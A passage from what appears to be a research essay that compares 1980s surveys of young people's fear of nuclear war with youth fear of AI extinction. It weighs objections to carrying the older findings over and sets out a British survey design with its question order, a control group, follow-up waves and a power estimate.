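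| Most of the worried are not ill; frequent fear marks a minority at risk | Good on the first half; one follow-up study on the second | Anxious teenagers fear whatever is in the news | Likely as a mark of risk; uncertain as a cause |
| Worry does not bring action without a sense of efficacy | Fairly consistent, mostly cross-sectional | Few useful private actions | Uncertain |
| Children hear from the media and rarely talk to parents | Strong | Parents who avoid the subject | Likely for the media; uncertain for the silence |
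| Adults' politics shape what is studied and reported | Strong | A political split over the danger | Likely |

### The case against any transfer

A sceptic could say that these findings carry over only because they are so general. Wording affects nearly every survey, and anxious people worry about most things. On this view, we learn nothing about AI from the nuclear studies that we couldn't learn from textbooks on surveys and anxiety. The more specific findings don't carry over. For example, we can't use the share of Toronto pupils who felt afraid of nuclear war in 1984 to estimate how many young people fear AI.

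The difference between generations is a more serious problem. In 1983 a frightening film was an isolated event, and its effects mostly seemed to fade within days. A teenager who watches one video about extinction today may be shown ten more the same week. If weekly fear becomes common as a result, it will no longer identify a vulnerable minority, and the Finnish result will not apply. Today's teenagers may also use the word "anxious" more freely than teenagers did in the 1980s, so the same survey answer could indicate less distress.

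People today can also imagine more ways for humanity to die out than young people could in 1983. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans ranked nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of AI as likely causes of human extinction.

Finally, the climate studies may not be an independent test. They use much the same kind of questionnaire as the nuclear studies did, so their results may agree more because of the shared method than because the fears are alike.

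The climate studies partly answer the objection about generations, because they all appeared between 2021 and 2025 and cover people under 25. As in the nuclear studies, answers varied greatly with the question, girls reported more fear, and the more worried tended to have lower moods. The effect of social media is unclear. Norwegian pupils who worried about the climate were less likely to spend over an hour a day on social media, while American adolescents distressed about the climate used it more. The objection is stronger against the nuclear studies' findings about single frightening films and family conversations, because both were quite different in 1983.

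### A survey that avoids the errors of the 1980s

Most of the mistakes in the 1980s studies are avoidable. The design below is for Britain, but it would work in most rich countries with another source of addresses.

The sample should come from random addresses. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a panel that admits only people living at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list. This costs more than letting anyone sign up, but it keeps out people who join for fun or because they care about the subject. The team would invite one child aged 11 to 17 from each household until it had 3,000. Starting at 11 matters because fear of nuclear war seems to have peaked at about 12. The invitation would truthfully describe a survey of young people's health, plans and worries, without mentioning AI. Children would answer on their own phones, where their parents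 couldn't watch.

The order of the questions matters most, and it should run from the general to the specific:

1. Mood, sleep and anxiety, on standard clinical scales, and plans for work, study and having children.
2. An unprompted question about the child's three greatest worries, then another about the three greatest dangers to the world.
3. A list of 16 worries in random order. Children say how often each has worried them in the past four weeks, then choose their top three.
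4. How likely they think a nuclear war, a climate catastrophe and the death of nearly everyone through AI are in their lifetime, with "don't know" as an answer.
5. Whether they themselves, many people acting together, or governments and companies could prevent each of these.
6. Where they have heard about AI extinction, whether they have discussed it with parents, friends or a chatbot, and what they have done about it.

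Asking children about their plans first avoids the task force's loaded question about the effects of the threat. Researchers can then compare the plans of worried and unworried children.

The list would include a parent's death, bad grades, being disliked, one's appearance, money at home, crime, finding a job, non-nuclear war, nuclear war, climate change, a new pandemic and an asteroid. It would also have four separate items on AI, so that worry about jobs isn't mistaken for fear of extinction: losing future jobs to AI, fake images of oneself, AI escaping human control, and AI killing nearly everyone. The asteroid item is meant to identify children who mark everything as a constant worry.

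One parent in each household would fill in a short form about their own worries. This would show whether children underestimate their parents' worry about AI, as Swedish pupils underestimated adults' worry about nuclear war.

Researchers who survey children also have to check that the questions don't frighten them. The team would randomly choose 600 of the 3,000 children to get a list without the item about AI killing nearly everyone, and would not ask them the later questions about extinction. Two weeks later, all 3,000 would answer the unprompted questions again. If the other 2,400 named AI more often than the 600 did, the questionnaire had given them the idea or reminded them of it. None of the nuclear surveys included this check.

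To limit the influence of politics, a campaigner and a sceptic should both approve the wording, and the team should publish its questions and planned analysis before it sees any answers. Beardslee wanted researchers to interview and survey the same young people over time. In this study, interviewers could talk several times over a year with 60 of the children, 20 who are often afraid of AI, 20 who are occasionally afraid and 20 who never are, without knowing which group each child is in. The team would also put the same questions to a new sample every year, as the Michigan researchers did, because researchers who surveyed only in the month of Coxon's resignation could mistake a brief rise in fear for a trend.

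The follow-up should return to the original children after six months, a year and five years. The activists studied by Thompson and colleagues were more distressed about the climate at six months and less so at twelve, so a single follow-up could have suggested either a rise or a fall. The analysis would adjust for each child's anxiety and other fears at the start, including fears of illness and a parent's death, which the Finnish team did not measure.

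The sample size limits what the follow-up could find. Suppose 5 percent of the 2,400 children feared extinction by AI every week. If 70 percent of those 120 children were still answering after five years, 84 would remain. Suppose 42 percent of them then had a probable mental disorder, compared with 24 percent of the rest, as in the Finnish comparison between the most frightened and the unafraid. The team would detect that difference about 90 percent of the time, but would detect a 10-point difference only about half the time. If just 1 percent of the children feared AI every week, 17 would remain, and the team could say how rare such fear was but not whether it did lasting harm.
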